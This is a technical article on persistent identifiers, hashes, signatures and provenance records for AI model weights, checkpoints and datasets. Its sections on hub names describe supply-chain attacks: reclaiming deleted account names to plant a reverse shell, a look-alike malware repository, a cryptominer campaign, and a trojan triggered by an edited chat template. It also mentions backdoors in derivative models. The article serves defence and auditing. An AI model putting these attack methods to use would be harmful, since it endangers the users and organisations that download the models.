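# Persistent Identifiers and Provenance Chains for AI Model Weights, Checkpoints and Training Data

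## What a model's record of origin has to establish

A provenance record for an AI model is a statement of what the model derives from, by what process, who made it and when. A persistent identifier is a name, such as the DOI on a journal article, that an organization undertakes to keep pointing to the same object when the object moves. Both ideas are older than AI, but they matter for AI because developers now publish models as files that anyone can download, alter and republish. Hugging Face, the largest site for this (a "model hub"), held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) gives that count and describes the public account of which model came from which as running "almost entirely on the honor system". An auditor who receives one of these models, for a regulator or customer, has to work out what it is.

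### The parts of a release

The core of a release is its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Seven billion of them take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and publishers usually split larger models across several files. A configuration file gives the number and size of the model's layers. A tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces, and the wrong one gives the model different numbers for the same sentence. A chat template turns a conversation into a single text in the format the model requires, with markers for whose turn it is. Some releases also include code that runs on the user's machine when the model loads.

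The small files can change a model's behaviour as much as the large ones. FriendliAI (2025), a company that runs models for customers, warns that chat may break without a template, and that a missing end-of-text setting can cause endless or malformed output. An auditor therefore needs to check these files as well as the weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signed manifest (a list of all the files in a release with a hash of each) to keep the files consistent with one another.

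A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints so that a crashed run can resume, and for that purpose they often also save the optimizer state (the running totals that the training algorithm keeps for each weight). A run can produce many checkpoints, but many developers publish only the last. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute, releases models with many checkpoints and their training data. Hugging Face suggests its "storage buckets" for training checkpoints, which, unlike its model repositories, keep no version history. If a developer overwrites a checkpoint in a bucket, the bucket keeps no earlier version to compare with the new one.

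### How one model becomes many

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data and may change every weight. An adapter is a cheaper way to a similar end. The commonest kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product the software adds to it:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter with an inner width of 16 has 131,072 new numbers instead of 16.8 million. *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model*, Thinking Machines' manual page for a conversion tool, describes an adapter as one weight file and one configuration file. An adapter cannot be used without its base model, so *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, asks publishers to state the exact revision of the base and the chat template. The publisher can also merge the adapter into the base and release an ordinary full model.

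A merge combines the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest kind takes a weighted average, α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂. Another stacks layers from one parent on layers from the other. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes stacked merges in which the input layer comes from one parent and the output layer from the other. The tokenizer and most of the configuration come from the base model alone, so the ancestry of such a model differs from file to file.

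Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. The software keeps a shared scale *s* for each block of weights and replaces each weight with a small integer *q* so that *s* × *q* is close to the original. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a widely used open model, takes 4.4 gigabytes. The rounding loses information, so nobody can recover the exact parent from the copy.

Format conversion rewrites the same numbers for different software. It is usually harmless, but it changes the files thoroughly. Bin Adil and Aamir note that in Llama-family models, the usual converter to GGUF (a format for running models on ordinary computers) also reorders rows in some of the matrices.

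Real releases apply several of these steps in sequence. *Pramana* (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in the style of a school of Indian logic. It trained adapters, merged them into the base weights, and exported the result to 4-bit GGUF. Hugging Face suggests a separate repository for quantized copies, but the project put them in the same repository as the full-precision model, so one repository name covers several objects with different contents.

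Which models count as derived depends partly on the definition. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from the Hugging Face hub, counts a model as derived if it reuses another model's weights, but not if it shares only an architecture or code. Under that definition, training on another model's outputs does not make a model derived, and those outputs belong in the record of its training data. The hub's own labels are narrower. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, which documents the descriptive page attached to each model, provides labels for four relations to a parent model (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version) but none for a plain format conversion.

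The resulting families are large. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models and found that a single IBM model had 146 recorded derivatives across five generations. There is no agreed count of the biggest family, Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. A Hugging Face report from the same month, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 on its hub. Alibaba did not limit its figure to one hub, which may explain some of the gap.

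### Five questions about one file

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the task of model forensics as answering "What model is this?" and what has changed since its release. It helps an auditor to split these two questions into five: whether this is the same object, whether anyone can still obtain it, who vouches for it, what it derives from, and whether the account of its derivation is true.

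In an invented case, a hospital's software supplier hands an auditor a 4.4-gigabyte file and says it is a 4-bit copy of Clinic-7B, which a university lab fine-tuned from Heron-7B, an open model from a company called Heron. The supplier downloaded the copy from fastquants, a hub account unconnected to the lab.

To check whether this is the file the hospital tested, the auditor computes its hash, a short, fixed-length value that changes if any bit of the file changes. If it matches the hash the hospital recorded during testing, the file is the same. Comparing it with the hash of the lab's own release wouldn't show whether anyone had tampered with the file, because quantization also changes the hash.

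*Can anyone still obtain it?* Suppose the lab has since moved its models to a university archive and the old link is dead. A persistent identifier would still lead to Clinic-7B through a resolver, a service that looks up the model's current address. This works only if the lab registered an identifier and someone updated the address after the move.

To establish who vouches for the file, the auditor needs a digital signature. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. An attestation is a signed statement bound to the hash of the object it describes. The lab's signature covers only its own 16-bit files, so for the 4-bit file the auditor needs a signature from fastquants and then has to decide whether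 to trust fastquants.

*What does it derive from?* Each step in a model's derivation should have a provenance record. The record from fastquants should identify the version of Clinic-7B and the quantization tool and settings, and the lab's should identify Heron-7B and the patient letters used for fine-tuning. Together, such records give the model's lineage, the chain or graph of datasets and models it descends from. In practice, many links are missing. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a listed parent, though some of the others have none because their makers trained them from scratch. A model card doesn't guarantee that the lineage is documented. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, but the shortest was 11 characters long.

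None of the tools described so far can show whether that account is true, since fastquants could sign a false record as easily as a true one. The auditor has to test the model itself. One way is to quantize Clinic-7B again with the stated tool and settings and check whether the same file comes out. Another is to compare the weights statistically. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared samples of weights from a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original, the similarity was 0.998 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Against an unrelated model of the same shape, it was 0.003. A result like the first would strongly support the claim that Clinic-7B is the parent, but it wouldn't show which patient letters the lab used.

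The Coalition for Secure AI sorts signed claims similarly. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash, a provenance claim ties it to a process and its inputs, and a property claim ties it to a property such as a test score. Each claim takes the form "as attested by identity A", and the group acknowledges that consumers must first decide whether they trust A.

### Assigned names and computed names

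The case above uses two kinds of name, which fail in different ways. An organization assigns the first kind, such as a DOI or a repository name. It is readable and can outlast a change of address, but whoever controls it can make it point to different contents. The second kind is a content-addressed identifier, usually a hash, which anyone can compute from the object. A person with a copy can therefore check the identifier without asking anyone. But the identifier doesn't show where to find a copy, and even correcting a typo in a configuration file changes it.

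A sound record therefore links a name to the hashes of the files it referred to on a given date. Common practice falls short of this. On Hugging Face, the fields where uploaders list a parent model and training datasets take repository names, not hashes. If the parent's owner later replaces the files, the child's entry still looks correct.

The model documentation form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has fields for a unique model name, evidence of authenticity such as a secure hash, and the models from which the provider built this one. Auditors can't count on every provider completing the form, because the code is voluntary and its documentation measures exempt qualifying open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. Providers give the hash to authorities on request, but not to the companies that build on the model, which could make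 the most use of it. Providers describe training data by broad category, such as web crawling or user data, so the form would not reveal whether they used a particular dataset.

### Who needs the answers

If a dataset's owner withdraws it, for instance because it contains private records, someone has to find every model trained on it, directly or through an ancestor. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a model implicitly inherits its ancestors' training data, so the search has to include all descendants of each model trained directly on the dataset. If a model's record omits its parent, the search misses that model and all its descendants. The models trained directly on the dataset may also be hard to identify, because Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions* leaves it to the uploader to state the training data.

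Safety evaluators and their readers need to know that the tested model is the released one. Readers can check this if the test report gives hashes of the tested files, but not if it gives only the model's name. Even with hashes, the results apply only to those exact files, not to derivatives. Casper and colleagues list quantization and merging among the changes known to impair a model's safety, so the hospital in the invented case cannot rely on tests of the 16-bit Clinic-7B.

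The licence label on a derivative model is weak evidence of what its user may do. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to loosen from parent to child, moving from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive ones, and that the new terms sometimes depart from the parent's. A company checking a licence therefore needs a lawyer to read the licence of every model up the chain.

Finding a model's descendants is most urgent after tampering. If someone has planted a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) in a popular model, its developer can take down the original but cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. The developer can only warn people, and to do that it has to know which models descend from the tampered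 files and which descend from a clean version with the same name.

### Whom an auditor may have to distrust

The publisher is the obvious source of a model's history but has the most to gain from making it flattering. In June 2024, Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In 2025, an anonymous group argued from the weights that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from a Qwen model. Huawei denied it, and Bin Adil and Aamir report that no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. A signature does not prevent a publisher from lying, but it does make the lie attributable. Even if the publisher is honest, a dishonest employee could alter the weights between the end of training and the release. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants the training system to sign the weights as early as possible, with a further attestation at publication.

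The hub that stores the files, or an intruder on its servers, could change them. Signing protects against this only if users check the signature and already know which key belongs to the publisher. Even then, a hub could keep serving an old, flawed version with a valid signature, so the Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk is too strong. Hubs also write part of the record themselves. For example, if an uploader names a parent model but not the type of relation, Hugging Face infers it.

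A re-uploader, like fastquants in the invented case, usually provides a useful service. Unsloth, which publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds of other developers' models, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. But each conversion breaks the link to the original publisher's signature, so the auditor has to trust the re-uploader's account of where the file came from unless somebody repeats the conversion.

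An outside attacker can pose as any of these parties by stealing a signing key or opening an account under a name that resembles a trusted one. Long chains give the attacker more opportunities, because one bad step anywhere can introduce a backdoor that later models may inherit. Separate attestations from separate systems make an attack harder to hide, because the attacker would have to compromise both the machines that produced the model and the infrastructure that issues the signing keys.

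## Choosing names that still lead to the right model or dataset

The best-known persistent identifier is the DOI (Digital Object Identifier). Publishers first used DOIs for journal articles, and archives now also assign them to datasets, software and models.

### How a DOI leads to its object

A DOI has two parts with a slash between them. In 10.1007/978-3-030-30760-8_15, the prefix 10.1007 belongs to the publisher Springer, which chose the rest for one book chapter. Neither part gives a location, so finding the chapter takes several steps:

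1. The reader opens the DOI as a web address, with "doi.org/" in front of it.
2. The server at doi.org looks the DOI up in the Handle System, a database spread over many servers. A central registry shows which server holds the records for the prefix, and that server returns the record for the DOI.
3. The record contains the chapter's current web address, and doi.org redirects the reader's browser there.
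4. Springer's own server takes over and may redirect the browser again.

Klein and Balakireva (2020), in *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, traced this DOI through three addresses. Only the first came from doi.org, and Springer controlled the rest.

The publisher also has to keep the record current through a registration agency, usually Crossref for journal articles and DataCite for datasets. The agency collects the object's address and a public description of it (title, creators, year, publisher), and its members agree to update both. If the lab in the invented case moved Clinic-7B without telling DataCite, the model's DOI would still resolve, but to a page that no longer exists.

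Most DOIs lead to a landing page that describes the object and links to its files, so a program can't count on a DOI to deliver a file. A careful archive keeps that page after withdrawing an object, with a note of what the object was and why it was withdrawn. An auditor can then at least learn that the model existed.

### Handles, ARKs and PURLs

An organization can also use the Handle System without DOIs. It gets its own prefix and registers names on a handle server, and it does not have to supply a description. Many university archives do this.

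An ARK (Archival Resource Key) looks like ark:12345/x7b2, where 12345 identifies the organization that assigned the name. Any organization that keeps information can get a number for free and then create as many ARKs as it likes, without registering each one with an agency. This makes ARKs practical for training checkpoints, because a lab that saves 500 of them can name each one as it saves it and later drop the names of those it doesn't keep. ARKs also suit objects with parts, because a resolver can store one address for a whole release and append whatever follows the name, so that ark:12345/x7b2/config.json leads to the configuration file. Many ARK services also provide a description of the object and a statement of how long the organization intends to keep it, though no agency holds the organization to that statement.

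A PURL (persistent uniform resource locator) is simpler. It is an ordinary web address on a site that only redirects, and its owner edits the target when the object moves. The Internet Archive runs the best-known such site, purl.org. A PURL needs no description of the object, but it is tied to a single domain name, and losing that domain means losing the PURL. A DOI or an ARK could survive the closure of its usual resolver, because another resolver could look up the same string.

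All of these identifiers work only as long as somebody maintains them. For a published model, a DOI is usually the better choice, because journals and citation indexes recognize it and the registration agency keeps a public description of the model even if the link fails. ARKs make more sense for the many intermediate files that a lab wants to track but may never publish.

### One version or all versions

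Models change after release. If the lab corrects Clinic-7B's tokenizer and publishes version 1.1, the old DOI could lead either to the old files or to the new ones. Zenodo, a general research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, registers two DOIs with the first upload. One always leads to that version, while the other stands for all versions and leads to the newest. Each later version gets its own DOI, and the descriptions at DataCite record which versions belong together.

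A citation that credits the lab for Clinic-7B as a project can use the all-versions DOI. A test report should cite the DOI of the version tested, because its results apply only to that version and a reader who follows the all-versions DOI two years later may arrive at a different one. The two DOIs often differ only in their last digits, and nothing in them shows which is which, so an auditor who finds a DOI in a report has to open it to see what it covers.

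Even with a DOI for one version, only a hash can show that the archive hasn't swapped the files.

### DOIs on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has offered DOIs for models and datasets since October 2022, when *Introducing DOI* (2022) announced a partnership with DataCite. To get a DOI, the owner presses a button in the repository's settings and agrees that Hugging Face may pass their full name to DataCite. They can edit the list of authors to credit other contributors. According to Hugging Face's manual page, *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*, each DOI belongs to the revision that is current when it is generated, meaning the state of the repository after a particular change. When the model changes, the owner can generate a new DOI, and the earlier one then counts as outdated. Because the owner has to do this by hand, the newest files may have no DOI.

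Once a repository has a DOI, its owner can't delete it, rename it or change its visibility without asking Hugging Face's support staff. This helps auditors, because without a DOI, owners can delete a model from its settings page, and Hugging Face warned in *You can now delete a model from the website!* that nobody can undo this.

Hugging Face staff can lift the lock that a DOI places on a repository. In September 2024, tomson104, in *Locked by DOI model*, asked how to delete a model after locking it by accident, and meganariley (2024) replied for Hugging Face that the company could help. nioni, in *Delete a repository with DOI*, had made the same mistake and got no answer to two emails to support, but a request on the company's chat server solved the problem. Undoing such accidents is reasonable, but it means that the permanence of a Hugging Face DOI depends on how the company judges each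 request.

The lock also doesn't stop owners from changing the files. The manual page lists deletion, renaming and visibility changes as the locked actions. It also describes getting a new DOI for each new version, which implies that owners can keep editing. Anyone who follows an older DOI to a repository therefore has to check that the files shown belong to the revision the DOI covers.

### How well DOIs and archives have lasted

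Klein and Balakireva randomly sampled 10,000 DOIs from more than 93 million that the Internet Archive had crawled, and sent four kinds of request to each. The first was a HEAD request, which asks a server only for the headers that describe a page. The second was a GET request, which asks for the page itself. The third was a GET request with details that a browser would normally send, such as its name and cookies. For the fourth, a program operated a real Chrome browser.

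They ran the test from a rented Amazon machine and from inside the network of their employer, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which many publishers recognize as a subscriber. The table gives the share of DOIs for which the last address in the chain returned a success code.

| Kind of request | From outside the research network | From inside |
|---|---|---|
| HEAD | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Plain GET | 53.1% | 76.1% |
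| GET with browser details | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| Chrome browser | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| All four succeeded | 48.3% | 66.9% |

Klein and Balakireva take the 48.3% as a strong sign that scholarly publishing isn't as persistent as it should be, but the other rows support a milder reading. Chrome can't reach an article that has vanished, yet it succeeded for 88% of the DOIs from the same outside machine, so most of the gap must come from servers that respond differently to different kinds of request. The clearest example is plain GET requests from outside, about 40% of which ended on a redirect code. A redirect sends the client to another address, so it should never be the last step. The problem isn't limited to DOIs. When the researchers sent the same requests to 10,000 of the most popular addresses on the web, only 53.6% succeeded with all four.

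The share of lost objects may be lower or higher than the 10% to 12% of DOIs that failed in Chrome in the study. Some of those failures were pages that refused access or chains that stopped at a redirect, so the objects may still have existed. The researchers also recorded response codes without checking the pages, so a dead DOI counted as a success if the publisher's server responded with its home page.

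Because of this inconsistency, a script that fetches a dataset by DOI may fail even when a person can find the dataset in a browser. The script's request is more like the plain GET request than like one from Chrome.

A DOI is also of little use if the archive behind it closes. In *Disappearing repositories*, Strecker, Pampel and colleagues (2023) searched for closures in re3data, a registry of research data repositories. Of its 3,069 entries in January 2023, 223 had an end date. The researchers visited each of those sites and removed duplicates and repositories that did not meet their definition of closure, which left 191, or 6.2% of the registry. The median age at closure was 12 years. Of the 191, 44% had migrated their data to another repository and 12% still gave limited access to it, so at least 44% had done neither.

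The 6.2% figure is probably too low, because the search began with entries that had an end date, which is an optional field. It also mixes new repositories with old ones, so it does not measure an archive's chance of surviving for decades. Strecker and colleagues cite Attwood and colleagues (2015), who followed biological databases for 18 years and found that 75% had closed or stopped updating their content by the end, while only 7% had moved to new sites. Biological databases may not be typical, and a database that is no longer updated can still be readable.

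Migration keeps a citation working only if someone also updates the DOI to the new address. A publisher choosing an archive should therefore ask whether the archive has a plan for handing over its holdings. CoreTrustSeal, which certifies repositories, asks applicants the same question.

### When a hub name stops working

Neither study covers model hubs, where most users refer to a model by its repository name and not by a DOI. Such a name can stop leading to the model, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator that the AI company Runway published on Hugging Face as runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5. The repository disappeared in August 2024, according to muhammad-mujtaba-ai's warning to other users, *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*. ZXC172's description of an archival copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, attributes the removal to Runway.

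The reason is not clear. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised the possibility that it was because people had used the model to produce images of child sexual abuse. Hugging Face had also marked the repository earlier as having disputed intellectual property rights. In a discussion thread, *Report : Legal issue(s)*, it asked Runway and Stability AI, which had funded the model, to comment.

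Visitors to the old address now get a 404 error, which only means that the server has nothing to display. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 asked for help with the download, and someone replied that the owner might have deleted the model or made it private, or the user might have mistyped the name. Stability AI's pages for Stable Diffusion 2 later began returning the same error, and users there could not tell why either.

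The removal also broke software for users who did not know it relied on Runway's repository. Nair warned users of Diffusers, a library for running image models, that one of its functions fetched settings from that repository when loading a model from a single file. The function still worked on computers with a saved copy of the repository, but on others it failed until the user directed it to a different copy.

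Of the many copies available, the main one belongs to *SD v1.5*, a community account with a single member, whose listing shows 2.36 million downloads. Another, by flishh, has a notice in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* saying that it has no connection with Runway. The weights are therefore still available, but no longer from the account that established their authenticity. An auditor who recorded the hashes of Runway's files before August 2024 can check any of these copies against them in minutes, but one who recorded only the name has to find someone else who kept the hashes. Derivatives whose cards give the old name as their parent have the same problem, because that link no longer works.

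### When a stranger takes over a name

A dead name at least produces an error, so it is worse if the name starts working again under a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that this can happen on Hugging Face because anyone can register a deleted account's name. They work for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Suppose that Heron, the company that published the base model in the invented case, deletes its account, and requests for Heron/Heron-7B start to fail. A stranger then registers the name Heron and uploads a model called Heron-7B that contains malicious code. Every script that downloads Heron/Heron-7B by name now installs the stranger's files.

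Suppose instead that a larger company, Crane, buys Heron, transfers the model to Crane/Heron-7B and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so scripts keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. But if a stranger then registers Heron and creates a new Heron-7B repository, it takes precedence over the redirect, and the scripts fetch the stranger's files without showing an error. This order of precedence is sensible for an honest owner who wants to reuse an old name. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, patrickramos wanted to do this with one of their own repository names, and Hugging Face treated the leftover redirect as the problem to fix.

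Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on two commercial catalogues, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both listed models whose original accounts no longer existed, and Google's still marked its examples as verified. For each catalogue, they registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell, code that gives an outsider command-line access to the machine running it. On Google's service they reached a container with limited access to the rest of the system, and on Microsoft's they gained the permissions of the machine that served the model. They then removed the malicious code. The study reports no case of criminals using the attack.

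Unit 42 also found reusable names in the model catalogue of Kaggle, Google's data science site, and in thousands of open-source projects. Some were in default settings and example notebooks, where few people would look for a security problem.

Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose account has disappeared, and prevents customers from deploying them. The scan protects Google's customers but doesn't stop anyone from registering the names of the missing accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but mentions no change by either.

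Hugging Face has since made accounts harder to steal. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that from June 2026 publishers can upload models from automated build systems without storing a secret access token there. A later entry introduces sign-in by fingerprint, face or security key. Neither measure helps once an owner has deleted the account. Unless Hugging Face confirms that it now retires the names of deleted accounts, an auditor should assume that anyone can claim them.

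Publishers can prevent the problem by keeping the old account open after a merger, even if it is empty. Renaming an organization is also risky. In a July 2026 summary in *How to change your username*, a forum user notes that Hugging Face documents redirects for a renamed repository but not for a renamed organization. The user also describes a 2022 fault in which a web browser followed a redirect from an old model name but Transformers, the most common library for loading models, did not.

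### When a name imitates another

An attacker can also choose a new name that resembles a genuine one. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Its repository was openai/privacy-filter. In early May, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared, and HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it contained malware.

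The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched it was named "_verify_checksum_integrity", as though it were checking that the files were intact.

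The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. A user who chose between the two repositories by popularity would have relied on figures the attacker had probably faked. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

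HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, which normally means registering a misspelling of a popular name. Here the model name was identical and the account name was a plausible alternative to OpenAI's, which is harder for software to catch. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how developers name models, had no example of a look-alike attack on a model hub to cite, but it warned that tools built to spot small spelling changes would miss some attacks on models. Model names often differ only slightly from one another, so a small change is less suspicious than it would be in ordinary software.

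A campaign that began in September 2026 took advantage of this. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner instead of a model. It had 28,412 downloads by October 28, though not every download means an infected machine. The script ran only if the user had enabled a setting that lets a repository's own code run. Hugging Face's automatic scanners did not flag it. After the hub removed the accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

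Removal is therefore too slow to rely on. It is safer to take the account name from the developer's own website or paper than from the hub's search results or trending list.

### Pinning a commit

A script that downloads a model by name alone gets the newest files under that name, whoever put them there. Unit 42 mainly recommends pinning the download to one commit, a recorded state of the repository. Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face's repositories, gives every commit a hash that depends on its contents and the history before it.

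Hugging Face's download function has a "revision" setting that accepts a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Only the hash fixes the version, because a branch moves forward with every change and an owner can delete a tag and recreate it at a different commit. Hugging Face requires the full 40-character hash, not the seven-character short form that people often quote.

Suppose the hospital's software requests Heron/Heron-7B at a commit its staff recorded in March, and a stranger has since taken over the name. The stranger's repository has different files and a different history, so none of its commits has the recorded hash, and the download fails with an error. Without the pinned commit, the same request would have installed the stranger's model. The stranger could make the pinned request succeed by uploading a copy of the original commit, but then the hospital would receive the original files.

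Pinning a model to a commit prevents silent substitution, but the model can still become unavailable. If the original repository is gone, the commit is usually gone too, and the download fails. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* is therefore too optimistic in saying that pinning ensures the trusted version "will be fetched even if the namespace changes hands". Preventing an outage requires a stored copy, so Unit 42 recommends that organizations keep their own copies of models for sensitive systems, after scanning and checking them.

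A pin also guards against changes by the account's current owner. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) covers a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the hub, which the security site malspark published in November 2026. Two of the models it found, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows trojan attached after the end of the weights, in data that the software that runs models does not read. On November 26 the owner changed the chat template so that every reply began with a command to unpack and run the trojan. Users who had pinned an earlier commit would have avoided the new template, but the trojan would still have been in their files. Pinning therefore does not replace examining the files beforehand.

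Each pin applies to only one repository. An adapter's configuration file usually identifies its base model by name, and some models load their code from a second repository. If the hospital pins an adapter but not its base, a stranger who takes over the base model's name can still change what the hospital runs.

### Which name to use for which purpose

No single name meets all three needs: a citation must still work after the model or dataset moves, a download must deliver the same files every time, and an audit file must remain useful after the original has disappeared.

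| Purpose | What to use | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a tested or published model or dataset | The DOI for that version, with the commit hash if the files are on a hub | The publisher fails to update the DOI, or the archive closes |
| Crediting a project as a whole | The all-versions DOI, where the archive offers one | The DOI leads to newer files than the ones the writer used |
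| Keeping track of many unpublished checkpoints | An ARK for each | The organization stops maintaining its ARKs |
| Automated download | The account and model name with the full commit hash, or a stored copy for critical systems | The owner deletes the model and the download fails |
| Audit file | The repository name, full commit hash, any DOI, the download date, a hash of every file and a stored copy if the licence allows it | The files match the record, but the publisher's account of their origin is false |

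## Fixing the exact contents of weights and checkpoints

Pinned commits and lists of file hashes are useful because it is very hard to find two different files with the same hash. How hard depends on the hash function and on who is trying. What a match proves also depends on which bytes were hashed.

### What a matching hash proves

SHA-256, the usual choice for model files, produces a 256-bit hash, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Some files must share a hash because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has published a practical way to find two that do.

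An auditor relies on two properties of the hash function. *Second-preimage resistance* means that nobody can take an existing file and find a different file with the same hash. For an ideal hash of *n* bits, finding one would take about 2ⁿ attempts. *Collision resistance* means that nobody can find any two different files with the same hash. Collisions are easier to find because the attacker chooses both files, so an ideal hash requires only about the square root of 2ⁿ attempts.

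The two properties protect against different people. In the invented case, second-preimage resistance stops fastquants, or an intruder on the hub, from replacing the lab's published file with another that has the same hash. Only collision resistance stops the lab itself from preparing a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, then giving the harmless one to the evaluators and the harmful one to the hospital.

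Finding two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, known as a collision, would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and no published attack comes close to succeeding. With the older MD5 function, a laptop can produce a collision in seconds, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, another older function. Neither older function has a practical second-preimage attack, which would produce a different file matching the hash of an existing one. A match with an old MD5 hash is therefore still good evidence that a file wasn't damaged in download or altered by an outsider, but it doesn't rule out a publisher who prepared two files with the same hash in advance.

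### One hash for a whole release

Hashing a release's manifest gives a single value, the root, that covers every file in the manifest. For a release with folders, the software can build a tree by hashing each file, then each folder's list of names and hashes, and finally the top-level list.

Suppose Clinic-7B has its weights in one folder and its settings in another. Version 1.2 differs from version 1.1 only in the chat template, where the lab removed an instruction not to suggest drug doses. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

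| Object | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| weights/model-1.safetensors | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| weights/model-2.safetensors | b094 | b094 |
| **weights folder** | 3fa8 | 3fa8 |
| settings/config.json | e5d2 | e5d2 |
| settings/tokenizer.json | 90b7 | 90b7 |
| settings/chat_template.jinja | 1d46 | **c8f3** |
| **settings folder** | a27b | **5e09** |
| **Root** | 64c1 | **f83d** |

The hospital can see from the new root that something has changed, and can use the folder hashes to trace the change to the template. Any earlier comparison of the weights with Heron-7B still applies, because the weights are the same. The earlier safety tests don't apply to the new version, because the model now receives different instructions. An auditor who had recorded only the weight hashes would have missed the change.

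*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a hierarchy of hashes for hardware benchmarks and proves that it makes tampering detectable. If someone alters a file, its hash no longer matches the entry in the list above it. If they correct that entry, the list's own hash changes, and so on up to the root. To escape detection, they would need a SHA-256 collision or preimage. This only works if the auditor already has the correct root. Someone who rewrites a file and recalculates every hash above it produces a consistent release with a different root, so the root must either be signed or come from somewhere the attacker can't edit.

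A tree also lets an auditor check one item without the rest. Suppose a lab puts 154 checkpoints into a binary tree, in which each hash above the bottom row covers two hashes below it. To show that one checkpoint belongs to the release, the lab sends that checkpoint and at most eight hashes, and the auditor calculates the root from them.

A good manifest also records where the files came from. The manifest in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) identifies each model by its full commit rather than by the "main" branch, which can change. It lists the SHA-256 of every file, the date of access, the tokenizer revision and a hash of the local configuration. The paper does not redistribute the weights of some models, but anyone who gets a copy elsewhere can check it against these SHA-256 hashes.

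A complete manifest can't reveal altered files if the program that checks them against it is faulty. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes an evaluation plan that required 240 files to match their manifest entries. One of the two checkers ran before the files existed. The other calculated the expected hash from archived text and compared it with a second hash of the same text, so it could never find a difference. An auditor who writes a manifest from a downloaded model and then checks the download against it makes the same mistake, because the expected hash has to come from an earlier, separate record.

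### SWHIDs

The SWHID (SoftWare Hash IDentifier) is a standard format for such hashes. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, developed it nearly ten years ago for its own collection and now uses it to track more than 50 billion items, according to Software Heritage's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID)*. It became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, in April 2025.

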